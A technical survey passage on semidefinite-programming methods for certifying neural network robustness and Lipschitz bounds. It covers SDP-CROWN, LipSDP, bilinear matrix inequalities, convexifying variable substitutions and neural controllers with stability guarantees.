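The paper illustrates the difference with a small network that computes −|x₁ − x₂| for positive inputs, with inputs restricted to the disc of radius 1 around (1, 1). The second layer has two neurons with pre-activations a₁ = x₂ − x₁ and a₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the output is −ReLU(a₁) − ReLU(a₂). Bound propagation encloses the disc in a box, which gives a range of −2 to 2 for each pre-activation and a lower bound of −2 on the output.

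SDP-CROWN uses the fact that (a₁, a₂) lies in a disc of radius 2 around zero. With c = (−1, −1) and g = (−½, −½), both φᵢ equal −½, so h = −½(4λ + 1/(2λ)). The best λ is 1/√8, which gives h = −√2 ≈ −1.41. This is the true minimum, because x₁ − x₂ reaches √2 on the disc.

SDP-CROWN drops most of the full relaxation, including the products of different neurons. Each neuron has its own 3 × 3 matrix, and the neurons in a layer are linked only through the length of the vector a. To get from one layer to the next, the method multiplies the radius of the ball by the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector. If these factors are well above 1, the balls soon become too large to be useful.

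The paper therefore tests only networks retrained to keep these factors small. The retraining lowers accuracy, and the smallest network, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, classifies only 79% of MNIST images correctly.

On ConvLarge, with a ball of radius 8/255, SDP-CROWN certified 63.5% of 200 images, taking 73 seconds per image. After a PGD attack, 72.5% of the images were still classified correctly. The best of the bound propagation methods, which also used branch and bound and cutting planes, certified 6%. SDP-CROWN's advantage was smaller over a much simpler method, which multiplies the stretching factors of all the layers and certified 47.5% in about a second. The radius is also small, allowing one colour value of one pixel to change by 8 of its 255 steps if nothing else changes.

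On the smallest network, with a radius of 1, SDP-CROWN certified 32.5% of images at 2.5 seconds per image, while the low-rank method, which uses the full relaxation, certified 53% at about 20 minutes per image.

### Keeping the shape of the region

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to networks without this special training. It traces the weakness of SDP-CROWN to two causes. First, a weight matrix turns a ball into an ellipsoid, usually a tilted one, which SDP-CROWN replaces with a ball or an axis-aligned ellipsoid. If the matrix stretches one direction ten times as much as another, the replacement can be ten times too wide in the narrow direction. Second, SDP-CROWN takes the slopes g from α-CROWN, the bound propagation part of α,β-CROWN, which chose them for a box.

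The new method lets the slopes vary and keeps the exact relation a = Wx + b, with x in an ellipsoid. The derivation then requires a number σ that is at least as large as the largest eigenvalue of

M = D Wᵀ diag(λ) W D,

where D contains the widths of the ellipsoid and λ now has one entry per neuron. Enforcing this exactly would mean solving a dense semidefinite program at every step. Chiu and colleagues use a simpler condition that guarantees it. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is at most the largest row sum of its absolute values, and this remains true if we first multiply each entry Mᵢⱼ by lⱼ/lᵢ for any positive numbers l.

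For M = [4 1; 1 ½], the unscaled row sums are 5 and 1.5, so the condition would require σ ≥ 5. With l₂/l₁ = 0.266, both sums become 4.27, the largest eigenvalue of M. When M has entries of both signs, even the best l may give a bound above the largest eigenvalue. In a convolutional layer, the entry of M for two inputs can be nonzero only if some filter window covers both, so a graphics processor can compute the sums quickly.

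The table gives the share of images that each method certified. The first two networks come from the SDP-CROWN paper, and the other four were not trained to limit their stretching factors.

| Network | Radius | PGD attack limit | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 1 | 50.5% | 39% | 32.5% | 44% | 49.5% |
| ConvLarge, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 72.5% | 6% | 63.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% |
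| MNIST, small, standard training | 0.15 | 98% | 29.5% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% |
| MNIST, small, adversarial training | 0.25 | 98.5% | 2.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10, small, standard training | 8/255 | 75.5% | 24% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A, adversarial training | 32/255 | 63.5% | 12.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% |

On the last four networks, the new method took between 4 and 25 seconds per image without branching, and β-CROWN took more than 100. Chiu and colleagues applied the exact relation only to the first layer of these networks. They did not use it on the first two networks, so the gains there come from other changes, such as the free slopes.

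The first row conflicts with the earlier paper. If an attack leaves only 50.5% of the images correctly classified, no sound method can certify more than that, yet the low-rank method reportedly certified 53%. Chiu and colleagues say they used the same networks, radii and settings, so either the images differed or some of the low-rank certificates were numerically wrong.

### Beside bound propagation with branching

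Bound propagation with branch and bound still leads the annual neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP. *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* (Wyllie, 2024) reports that Huan Zhang's team won in 2024 for the fourth year in a row. The team's tool, α,β-CROWN, which uses this approach, won again in 2025 and 2026. The 2025 competition had eight teams, 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

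This approach succeeds by computing a great many bounds quickly, and the bounds keep getting faster to compute. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) adds a step to α,β-CROWN that uses the conditions from each split to shrink the input box and tighten the bounds on hidden neurons. One round took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor, while a linear programming solver needed 2.47 seconds for bounds of similar quality. In some cases the added step removed 96% of the subproblems. A semidefinite program that takes ten minutes to solve is too slow for such a search, even if its bound is much tighter.

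Semidefinite bounds can still be used within branch and bound if they are fast enough to compute. For the last column of the table, Chiu and colleagues kept the branch and bound procedure of α,β-CROWN and replaced only the bound for each subproblem. They compute the term that takes the most computation once, before the first split, and reuse it in every subproblem. Their formula also extends to boxes, but their experiments cover only balls, where ordinary bound propagation is weakest.

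## How does a bilinear matrix inequality arise when the weights are also variables?

All the programs so far take the weights as given. Someone who trains a network can instead look for weights that have a proof. The specification then becomes a constraint on the weights, and a common choice is a limit on the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

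From here on, L stands for this constant or a bound on it, not the number of layers. Limiting L proves robustness for every input at once. If the input moves by at most ε, the difference between two class scores changes by at most √2·L·ε. With L = 1, an image whose correct class leads every other class by 1 keeps its label under any change of size up to about 0.7.

Lipschitz limits are also used outside robustness. A Wasserstein GAN trains a network that generates data against a second network that tries to tell generated data from real data, and the second network must have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Pauli, Funcke and colleagues (2022) enforce this limit with a matrix inequality in *Neural network training under semidefinite constraints*.

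### The LipSDP matrix

That inequality comes from LipSDP, which Fazlyab, Robey and three co-authors introduced in 2019. LipSDP uses the same slope restriction as DeepSDP but applies it to the difference between two runs of the network.

Take one hidden layer, f(x) = Vz with z = φ(Wx + b), where the slopes of φ lie between 0 and 1. Let Δ denote the difference between the two runs. The bias cancels, so the pre-activations differ by Δa = WΔx and the outputs by VΔz. For each neuron, the slope restriction becomes

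Δzᵢ(Δaᵢ − Δzᵢ) ≥ 0.

Give neuron i a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 and collect the multipliers in a diagonal matrix Λ. By the S-procedure, L is a valid bound if

L²‖Δx‖² − ‖VΔz‖² − 2ΔzᵀΛ(WΔx − Δz) ≥ 0 for all vectors Δx and Δz.

As a matrix, the condition reads

[L²I −WᵀΛ; −ΛW 2Λ − VᵀV] ⪰ 0.

The term VᵀV is quadratic in the weights, and the Schur complement removes it:

[L²I −WᵀΛ 0; −ΛW 2Λ −Vᵀ; 0 −V I] ⪰ 0.

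Each further layer adds one block. With two hidden layers, weights W₀, W₁ and W₂, and multipliers Λ₁ and Λ₂, the matrix is:

| | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Input** | L²I | −W₀ᵀΛ₁ | 0 | 0 |
| **Layer 1** | −Λ₁W₀ | 2Λ₁ | −W₁ᵀΛ₂ | 0 |
| **Layer 2** | 0 | −Λ₂W₁ | 2Λ₂ | −W₂ᵀ |
| **Output** | 0 | 0 | −W₂ | I |

The matrix is block-tridiagonal (only the diagonal blocks and their direct neighbours can be nonzero) because each layer interacts only with the layers next to it. It has one row for every input, hidden neuron and output. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), LipSDP gives the least conservative bounds of any method with polynomial-time guarantees, but it scales badly to the deep and wide networks that people use in practice.

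Pauli and colleagues extend the same construction to other properties by replacing L²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δf‖² with any quadratic expression in Δx and Δf. For instance, ΔxᵀΔf can be used to prove that the network is monotone, meaning that ΔxᵀΔf ≥ 0 for every pair of inputs.

### Linear in each group, bilinear in both

If the weights are fixed, every entry of the matrix is linear in L² and the multipliers, so the condition is an LMI, and minimising L² subject to it is the semidefinite program LipSDP. If the multipliers are fixed instead, every entry is linear in L² and the weights, so the condition is again an LMI. Pauli, Koch and colleagues train networks this way in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020), with multipliers chosen in advance.

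If both are unknown, the blocks ΛW contain products of unknowns, and the condition is a bilinear matrix inequality (BMI). In general, a BMI in two groups of unknowns x and y has the form

F₀ + Σᵢ xᵢGᵢ + Σⱼ yⱼHⱼ + Σᵢⱼ xᵢyⱼKᵢⱼ ⪰ 0,

where F₀ and all the Gᵢ, Hⱼ and Kᵢⱼ are given symmetric matrices. Fixing y leaves an LMI in x, and fixing x leaves an LMI in y. An LMI is the special case in which every Kᵢⱼ is zero.

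A constraint that contains a product of unknowns can still be convex. For positive x and y, the condition xy ≥ 1 describes a convex set and is equivalent to the LMI [x 1; 1 y] ⪰ 0. The condition xy ≤ 1 describes a nonconvex set, because the points (2, ½) and (½, 2) satisfy it but their midpoint (1.25, 1.25), with product 1.5625, does not. No known method solves all BMIs efficiently.

The LMI in the weights also depends on the lower slope limit being zero. If an activation function has slopes between α > 0 and β, the top left block gains the term 2αβWᵀΛW, which is quadratic in the weights. This term has the wrong sign for the Schur complement, so the condition is not convex in W even when Λ is fixed. Pauli and colleagues' 2020 paper therefore sets α to zero, which is already the lower slope limit for ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid.

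### One neuron

For the network f(x) = v·ReLU(wx), the matrix is [L² −λw 0; −λw 2λ −v; 0 −v 1]. The Schur complement turns the condition into 2λ ≥ v² together with

L²(2λ − v²) ≥ w²λ².

For given weights, the smallest possible L² is the minimum of w²λ²/(2λ − v²) over λ. Setting the derivative to zero gives λ = v² and L = |wv|. This bound is exact because f has slope wv wherever the neuron is active.

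Now require L = 1 and let w, v and λ all vary:

| Point (w, v, λ) | 2λ − v² | w²λ² | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, ½, ¼) | 0.25 | 0.25 | holds |
| (½, 2, 4) | 4 | 4 | holds |
| midpoint (1.25, 1.25, 2.125) | 2.69 | 7.06 | fails |

No choice of λ would make the midpoint feasible, because the network with w = v = 1.25 has a Lipschitz constant of 1.5625. The set of admissible weights, |wv| ≤ 1, is not convex, whatever the method of proof. The networks at the first two points both compute ReLU(x), because a ReLU lets a positive factor pass through unchanged. Averaging their weights gives a function that is 56% steeper.

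If we fix λ, the admissible weights fill the ellipse λ²w² + v² ≤ 2λ, which is convex. Together, the ellipses for all positive λ make up the region |wv| ≤ 1. The weight pairs (2, ½), (½, 2) and (1, 1) all compute ReLU(x), but the ellipse for λ = 1 is the disc w² + v² ≤ 2, which contains only the last of them. Fixing λ for a ReLU neuron therefore excludes weights but no functions. With tanh, moving a scaling factor from one layer to the other changes the function, so fixing λ does exclude functions. Pauli and colleagues accepted this loss in 2020 and suggested taking the multipliers from a LipSDP run on an ordinary network trained for the same task.

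Treating the product λw as a single new unknown makes this particular condition convex.

### Comparison with the product of norms

The easiest bound on L to compute is the product of the layers' spectral norms, ‖V‖·‖W‖ for one hidden layer. LipSDP gives a tighter bound because it uses the fact that a neuron's output never falls when its pre-activation rises.

LipSDP's gain over the product of norms can be calculated exactly for a network with one input, one output and one hidden layer. Neuron i adds vᵢwᵢ to the slope of the network when it is active. Let p be the sum of the positive products vᵢwᵢ, and let q be the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. The product of norms is at least p + q, while LipSDP gives a bound L equal to the larger of p and q. The best multipliers are λᵢ = L|vᵢ/wᵢ|. LipSDP cannot give a lower bound, because its constraints allow each neuron any slope between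 0 and 1. The neurons with positive products can therefore all have slope 1 while those with negative products have slope 0, or the reverse.

For |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), both p and q equal 1. The product of the weight norms gives a Lipschitz bound of √2 · √2 = 2, while LipSDP proves the correct value of 1 with both multipliers equal to 1.

In deep networks the excess can build up from layer to layer. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which the product of norms was too large by factors from 100 to more than 10²⁰. The larger figure comes from the paper that introduced LipSDP.

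### A correction to the multipliers

That paper offered three variants of LipSDP, and the most accurate one was wrong. It allowed Λ to be more than diagonal, with an additional multiplier for each pair of neurons. This amounts to assuming

(Δzᵢ − Δzⱼ)(Δaᵢ − Δaⱼ − (Δzᵢ − Δzⱼ)) ≥ 0.

It resembles the pair constraint in DeepSDP, which is valid because it compares two neurons in a single run, and therefore two points on the same curve. With two runs there are four points, and the slope restriction does not cover them jointly. Pauli and colleagues gave a counterexample in 2020. Let the pre-activation of one ReLU rise from −1.5 to 0 and that of another from 0 to 1. The outputs then rise by 0 and 1, and the expression above equals (−1)(0.5 + 1) = −1.5. (Their version is twice as large, so it should read −3, though the paper prints −2. Only the sign matters.)

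They also found a network for which the flawed program gives an impossible bound. The function tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − ½ stays close to the cosine between −π/2 and π/2, and its steepest slope is about 0.93. With a multiplier coupling the two neurons, the matrix condition holds for arbitrarily small L, which would make the function constant. LipSDP with diagonal multipliers gives a bound of 1, and the product of norms gives 2. Bounds from the coupled version are not proofs, and only the diagonal version is still in use.

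### Are semidefinite bounds worth the trouble?

In the headings of one version of their paper, Kuang and colleagues call semidefinite programming "not sufficient" and "not necessary" for estimating Lipschitz constants. Two of them, Xu and Sivaranjani, had earlier developed ECLipsE, a faster relative of LipSDP that chooses the multipliers layer by layer instead of all at once.

One reason LipSDP's bound can be loose is that it ignores the biases, which cancel when we subtract two runs of the network. Consider 100 ReLU neurons with inputs x + 1, x + 2, …, x + 100, added with alternating signs. The neurons switch on one after another as x grows, so the slope is always 0 or 1. The product of the weight norms gives a Lipschitz bound of 100, and LipSDP gives 50. If we change the biases so that all the neurons with a minus sign switch on first, the slope reaches −50 and LipSDP's bound is exact.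 Both networks have the same weights, so no method that ignores the biases can give a valid bound below 50 for either.

This weakness comes from the global, bias-free form of the certificate, not from semidefinite programming itself. DeepSDP includes the biases, and the regional slope ranges that Hashemi and colleagues use also depend on them. For x between 5 and 6, all 100 neurons in the example are active, so every slope range shrinks to the single value 1 and the bound becomes exact.

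Dead neurons, which output zero for every input, can also make the bounds loose. The network ReLU(−1000·ReLU(1000x)) is always zero, but LipSDP and the product of norms both bound its Lipschitz constant by 10⁶. Kuang and colleagues use dead neurons to prove a hardness result. They add two neurons to a network so that the second either is dead, leaving the function unchanged, or adds an arbitrarily steep slope. Telling which requires deciding whether some input can bring a neuron into a given range. This is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method can always distinguish the two cases unless P = NP.

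The proof establishes hardness for a family of networks, which doesn't imply that every network, or a typical trained one, contains such a neuron. Kuang and colleagues reply that these neurons are hard to detect, so anyone who claims that ordinary networks are free of them must prove it. But a single network can be checked in practice by using an optimiser to search for two inputs between which the output changes steeply. If the slope it finds is close to the proven bound, no dead neuron is inflating that bound by much. In their own experiment, they planted a dead neuron in an MNIST network before training, and ECLipsE's bound remained 345 times too large. The hardness result applies equally to the product of norms, which Kuang and colleagues prefer.

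The case against necessity is mainly empirical. For a three-layer ReLU network of width 100 trained on MNIST, the product of norms was 26.78, while ECLipsE gave a bound of 17.88 in almost five minutes. Kuang and colleagues rescaled the neurons, moving positive factors from one layer to the next without changing the function, and searched for the factors that minimise the product. This gave 21.94 in 31 seconds. They conclude that rescaling accounts for more than half of the semidefinite method's advantage. The share is 54% when measured against ECLipsE, and would be no larger against LipSDP, whose bound can only be equal or lower. ECLipsE's bound is also still 18% below the rescaled one.

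The evidence is stronger for networks trained with a penalty on the product of norms. The product was 12.6 times the steepest slope an optimiser could find in a ReLU network trained without the penalty, and 1.27 times in one trained with it. For the penalised network, no correct bound can be more than 21% below the product, so a semidefinite program can improve on it only slightly.

However, such a penalty restricts which functions a ReLU network can represent. The slope of |x| changes by 2 at zero, and a ReLU network with one hidden layer can produce that change only if the product of norms is at least 2. A limit of 1 on the product therefore excludes |x|, while a limit of 1 on LipSDP's bound allows it. Kuang and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing ReLU with pairs of cosine and sine functions. The pair (cos a, sin a) moves at constant speed as a changes, so no part of its range is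 flat. For a layer A·cos(Wx) + B·sin(Wx) whose matrix W has full row rank, they prove that the product of norms exceeds the true Lipschitz constant by at most a factor of √2 times the condition number of W, the ratio of its largest to its smallest stretching factor. In their tests, such a network reached a lower classification loss than several established methods, some based on semidefinite constraints, for most of the Lipschitz limits tried. The argument that semidefinite bounds are unnecessary is therefore convincing when the activation function can be chosen and the network retrained, but much less so for a given ReLU network.

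Dropping LipSDP would not make the training problem convex. For the single neuron, limiting the product of norms gives |wv| ≤ 1, the same nonconvex region as before. The rescaling search minimises ‖VD‖·‖D⁻¹W‖ over diagonal matrices D, so when the weights are variables it also multiplies unknown weights by unknown scaling factors.

### A controller and its Lyapunov function

Products of weights and proof variables also appear when a network controls a physical system. Suppose the state x becomes Ax + Bu at each time step, where the matrices A and B are known and the network chooses the action u = Vz with z = φ(Wx). We can prove that the state always returns to zero by finding a Lyapunov function, which is positive everywhere except at zero and whose value falls at every step.

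The usual candidate is xᵀPx with an unknown matrix P. Adding the activation constraints with multipliers Λ, as before, and applying the Schur complement gives the condition

[P −WᵀΛ AᵀP; −ΛW 2Λ VᵀBᵀP; PA PBV P] ≻ 0,

where ≻ 0 means that the quadratic form is strictly positive for every nonzero vector. If the network is fixed, this is an LMI in P and Λ. If P and Λ are fixed, it is an LMI in V and W. If all of them are unknown, it is a BMI with two kinds of product, ΛW and PBV.

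The set of stabilising controllers is not convex here either. Suppose the state x has two components and becomes ½x + u at each step. The controller u = (2x₂, 0) is stable, since x₁² + 8x₂² falls at every step, and by symmetry so is u = (0, 2x₁). Their average, u = (x₂, x₁), is unstable because it multiplies the state (1, 1) by 1.5 at every step. A ReLU network with the four hidden neurons ReLU(±x₁) and ReLU(±x₂) can compute all three controllers by changing only the output weights V, so averaging the output weights of two stable controllers can produce an unstable one even when the hidden layer is fixed.

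## When does a change of variables make the problem convex?

A bilinear matrix inequality becomes linear if we can give each product of unknowns its own name and recover the original unknowns afterwards. LipSDP allows this. With one hidden layer, the hidden weights W enter its matrix only through the block ΛW, and the output weights V enter without a multiplier. If we set Y = ΛW, the condition becomes

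[L²I −Yᵀ 0; −Y 2Λ −Vᵀ; 0 −V I] ⪰ 0,

which is linear in L², Y, Λ and V together. Afterwards W = Λ⁻¹Y, which means dividing each neuron's row of Y by that neuron's multiplier. A multiplier of zero causes no trouble. A PSD matrix with a zero on its diagonal has only zeros in that row, so the neuron's output weights are zero and we can delete the neuron.

In a deeper network, each hidden layer has its own multipliers, and its incoming weights are multiplied only by those. One such substitution per hidden layer therefore makes the whole constraint linear, as Pauli and colleagues remark in their 2022 paper. For slopes between 0 and β, the only change is a factor β in front of each Y.

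Unlike fixing Λ in advance, the substitution excludes no network that LipSDP can certify, because every pair (W, Λ) with positive multipliers corresponds to exactly one pair (Y, Λ). For the single neuron f(x) = v·ReLU(wx) with L = 1, the condition in the new variables is

y² + v² ≤ 2λ, where y = λw.

The points that satisfy it fill a bowl, which is a convex set. The two networks from the previous section, whose midpoint was infeasible, now have a feasible one:

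| Point | y | v | λ | y² + v² | 2λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 2, v = ½ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| w = ½, v = 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| midpoint | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.125 | 3.125 | 4.25 |

The midpoint has w = 1.25/2.125 ≈ 0.59, so |wv| ≈ 0.74, which is below 1. This w is the average of 2 and ½ weighted by their multipliers, whereas their plain average was 1.25.

The two original networks both compute ReLU(x), but the midpoint computes 0.74·ReLU(x). In the new variables the network is Vφ(Λ⁻¹Yx + b), so its output depends on a quotient of unknowns. Pauli and colleagues note that the substitution adds this nonlinearity to the network. The constraint is now convex, but the whole problem is convex only if the objective is also convex in Y, Λ and V, which an ordinary training loss is not.

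### The sign condition

The substitution alone is not enough if the activation function has a positive minimum slope. For slopes between α and β, the condition for one hidden layer is

[L²I + 2αβYᵀΛ⁻¹Y −(α+β)Yᵀ; −(α+β)Y 2Λ − VᵀV] ⪰ 0,

because WᵀΛW = YᵀΛ⁻¹Y. Whether we can make this linear depends on the sign of αβ.

If αβ is negative, the new term subtracts from the top left block, and the Schur complement can absorb it by adding a row with the block √(2|αβ|)·Y and the diagonal block Λ. This covers activation functions that decrease slightly in places, such as GELU, whose slope ranges from about −0.13 to 1.13. If αβ is zero, as for ReLU, the term vanishes.

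If αβ is positive, the αβ term has the wrong sign for the Schur complement, as it did in the original weights. Take one neuron with slopes between ¾ and 1, and let L = 1 and λ = 1. The points (y, v) = (5, 0) and (0, 1) both satisfy the condition. Both networks are constant, because the first has zero output weight and the second has zero input weight. Their midpoint has w = 2.5 and v = ½, so its slope can reach 1.25, which exceeds L. The condition therefore cannot hold for this network with any λ, and the feasible set is not convex.

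The simplest option is again to set α to zero, as Pauli and colleagues did in 2022 for a network with leaky ReLUs, whose slope is 0.2 for negative inputs. This weakens the description of the activation function, which makes a proof impossible for some specifications.

### The loop transformation

A loop transformation keeps the exact slope range and changes the activation function instead. Let m = (α+β)/2 be the middle of the range and r = (β−α)/2 its half-width, and write

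φ(a) = m·a + r·ψ(a).

If φ has slopes between α and β, then ψ has slopes between −1 and 1. The product of these two limits is −1, so the sign condition holds for ψ. The network becomes

f(x) = V(mWx + rψ(Wx)) = Dx + Cψ(Wx), with D = mVW and C = rV.

For differences between two runs, ψ satisfies Δsᵢ² ≤ Δaᵢ², where s = ψ(a). Adding these constraints with multipliers Λ, substituting Y = ΛW and applying the Schur complement gives

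[L²I 0 Dᵀ Yᵀ; 0 Λ Cᵀ 0; D C I 0; Y 0 0 Λ] ⪰ 0.

This is linear in L², Λ, Y, C and D, so the problem is convex for the transformed matrix [D C; W 0], with W again contained in Y. The convexity does not extend to the original weights, because D and C come from an ordinary network only if D = (m/r)·CΛ⁻¹Y, which is not linear.

The equation disappears if the network also has a direct linear connection from input to output. Then f(x) = Ex + Vφ(Wx), so D = E + mVW, and we can get any D by choosing E. Averaging the two constant networks from the last example in the transformed variables, with equal multipliers of 0.03, gives ½φ(2.5x) − 1.09x. Its slope stays between about −0.16 and 0.16, so it meets the limit easily, but only because the direct connection cancels most of the slope.

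With more hidden layers, the transformed matrix contains more products. For two hidden layers with weights W₀ and W₁, one block is m·W₁W₀. Free variables in the transformed matrix therefore correspond to an ordinary layered network only if they satisfy several such equations.

### Stabilising controllers

*Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Yin, Seiler and colleagues, 2020) uses the loop transformation to train a network that imitates an expert controller and has a proof of stability. The plant is the linear system from the previous section, x⁺ = Ax + Bu, where x⁺ is the next state.

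They consider a lower slope limit of zero too coarse for this purpose. With that limit, the constraints allow every neuron to output zero, in which case the controller does nothing. A proof would have to cover that case too, which is impossible if the plant is unstable without control. One of their examples is an inverted pendulum, whose linear model, without control, multiplies one combination of angle and velocity by about 1.03 at every step.

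They therefore use a local sector, the same narrowing that DeepSDP uses when the range of a neuron's input is known. After the loop transformation, the controller has the form

u = N₁x + N₂s, a = N₃x + N₄s, s = ψ(a), with |sᵢ| ≤ |aᵢ|.

Let M = [A + BN₁ BN₂; N₃ N₄] be the matrix that maps (x, s) to (x⁺, a). Suppose that for all x and s that are not both zero,

x⁺ᵀPx⁺ + aᵀΛa < xᵀPx + sᵀΛs.

Since aᵀΛa ≥ sᵀΛs, the Lyapunov function xᵀPx falls at every step. The condition is MᵀHM ≺ H, where H is the block-diagonal matrix diag(P, Λ).

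M is linear in the controller, but it multiplies H from both sides. Now let Q = H⁻¹, multiply the inequality by Q on both sides and apply the Schur complement:

[Q (MQ)ᵀ; MQ Q] ≻ 0.

The matrix MQ contains the controller only through the product K = ÑQ, where Ñ = [N₁ N₂; N₃ N₄], so the condition is linear in Q and K. The controller is then Ñ = KQ⁻¹. This condition has the inverses of P and Λ on the right of the weights, whereas LipSDP has the multipliers themselves on the left.

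Other useful requirements are also convex in Q. Yin and colleagues consider the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1, from which the controller provably brings the state back to zero. They want the ellipsoid to stay inside a safe set given by linear inequalities, which gives linear constraints on P⁻¹. They also want the ellipsoid to be large, and the logarithm of its volume is concave in P⁻¹, so maximising that logarithm is a convex problem.

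The convex problem determines Ñ, but the trained controller has ordinary weights N, with Ñ = f(N), where f contains the products of consecutive layers described above. The sector limits also depend on N, because the weights determine which inputs each neuron can receive. The equation f(N)Q = K, which links training to the proof, therefore stays nonconvex.

### Controllers that see only a measurement

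Renaming the product ÑQ works because the controller reads the full state. Often the controller receives only a measurement Gx, where the known matrix G may have fewer rows than x has entries. The unknown K then appears between the known matrices B and G, and the products to rename have the form KGQ. We cannot choose such a product freely and then solve for K.

In 1997, Scherer and colleagues found a substitution for linear controllers with a memory ξ, which evolves in continuous time as

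dξ/dt = A_cξ + B_cGx, u = C_cξ + D_cGx.

The Lyapunov matrix P now covers x and ξ together. Partition it and its inverse as P = [S U; Uᵀ ∗] and P⁻¹ = [R T; Tᵀ ∗], where the starred blocks play no further role. The new unknowns are R, S, D_c and

- B̂ = UB_c + SBD_c,
- Ĉ = C_cTᵀ + D_cGR,
- Â = SAR + B̂GR + (UA_c + SBC_c)Tᵀ.

If dx/dt = Ax + Bu, multiplying the stability condition on both sides by a suitable matrix built from R and T turns its troublesome term into

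[AR + BĈ A + BD_cG; Â SA + B̂G],

which is linear in the new unknowns. The requirement that P be positive definite becomes [R I; I S] ≻ 0. To recover the controller, factor I − SR into U times Tᵀ and then solve for C_c, B_c and A_c in turn. Each step is an ordinary linear equation. The recovery works if the controller's memory has as many components as the plant's state.

*Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) extends this substitution to neural controllers. The controller is an implicit network, in which an equation defines the neurons' outputs and neurons may feed into each other in a loop. Its activation functions have slopes between 0 and 1, so the paper applies the substitution Y = ΛW to the weights leading into the neurons, together with Scherer's substitution for the controller's memory.

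The specification is dissipativity, which treats the system as a store of energy that may not grow by more than the disturbances supply. Different formulas for the supply express stability or a limit on how strongly disturbances affect the output. The plant may also contain an uncertain or nonlinear part, which quadratic constraints describe in the proof.

For a fixed description of the uncertain part and a fixed supply formula, their theorem shows that the LMI has a solution if and only if some controller with as many memory components as the plant has a proof of this type. The theorem also requires that the supply not grow with the size of the output, and that the uncertainty constraint contain no negative quadratic term in the signal that enters the uncertain part. Otherwise the Schur complement fails, as it did for αβ > 0.

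Junnarkar and colleagues call this a partial convexification because one product remains. If we also treat the multiplier for the plant's uncertain part as unknown, it multiplies the signal entering that part, which depends on the controller and on R, so we have a bilinear term again. Only two blocks of the description can stay free. One acts on the outputs of the uncertain part, the other on the disturbance, and neither multiplies a controller variable. Leaving the disturbance block free is enough to minimise the bound on how strongly the disturbance affects the output. But anyone who is unsure how best to describe the plant's uncertainty has to choose a description before solving the convex problem.

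### Staying close to a reference network

The substitutions so far make constraints convex, but the training loss depends on the original weights and stays nonconvex. *Convex neural network synthesis for robustness in the 1-norm* (Drummond, Guiver and Turner, 2024) avoids a loss on data by starting from an accurate trained network and looking for a more robust one with nearly the same weights.

"Nearly the same" means that every weight changes by at most ε, and the biases do not change at all. If Wʳ denotes the reference weights, the requirement is |Wᵢⱼ − Wʳᵢⱼ| ≤ ε. The unknown in the convex problem is Yᵢⱼ = λᵢWᵢⱼ, so multiply by the positive number λᵢ:

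−ελᵢ ≤ Yᵢⱼ − λᵢWʳᵢⱼ ≤ ελᵢ.

This is linear in Y and λ, so accuracy and robustness fit into a single SDP. No iteration between weights and multipliers is necessary.

Their robustness measure is the 1-norm of the change in the output, the sum of the absolute changes. Since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), two extra ReLUs per output can represent this sum. The output weights then lead into ReLUs like all the other weights, and get their own multipliers and substitution. The resulting bound is a constant γ plus terms that grow with the distance between the two inputs.

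The demonstration uses a model predictive controller for a system with two state variables. At every step, it plans the next ten control inputs, each limited to between −10 and 10, by solving a small optimisation problem. Its policy can be written exactly as an implicit ReLU network. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the new network reproduced the controller's behaviour, including the input limits, and the bound γ fell from 1,751 to 560. With ε = 0.1, it no longer reproduced the controller. Near ε = 0.3, γ fell sharply because the SDP returned a network that outputs zero for every input, which makes it perfectly robust but useless as a controller.

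The fall in γ from 1,751 to 560 probably comes more from the proof than from the controller. Two plans that respect the input limits can differ by at most 20 per step, or about 200 over the horizon, and both values of γ are far above that. The weight change of 10⁻⁵ left the controller's behaviour almost unchanged. The SDP may have found nearby weights for which this type of proof is tighter.

### Is the 2-norm to blame?

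The substitution Y = ΛW makes the usual Lipschitz bound in the 2-norm (the Euclidean norm) linear. Drummond and colleagues, however, say that this bound makes the matrix inequality bilinear and leads only to local optima, and they attribute convexity in large part to the 1-norm.

Their own problem would remain convex with a Lipschitz bound in the 2-norm. The LMI is linear in L², Y, Λ and V, the tolerance on the hidden weights is linear in Y and Λ, and the output weights have no multiplier, so their tolerance is linear as it stands. For example, start with the single neuron w = v = 1.25, whose Lipschitz constant is 1.5625, and allow each weight to change by 0.25. The SDP minimises L² subject to

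[L² −y 0; −y 2λ −v; 0 −v 1] ⪰ 0, λ ≤ y ≤ 1.5λ, 1 ≤ v ≤ 1.5.

Its solution is y = v = λ = 1, which gives w = 1 and L = 1. This is the best network within the tolerance.

The bilinearity they refer to comes from an earlier problem with a different objective. In *Reduced-Order Neural Network Synthesis with Robustness Guarantees*, Drummond, Turner and Duncan (2021) look for a small network that imitates a larger one by minimising the worst-case 2-norm error between the two over a box of inputs. The 2-norm causes no difficulty there either, because the Schur complement handles it.

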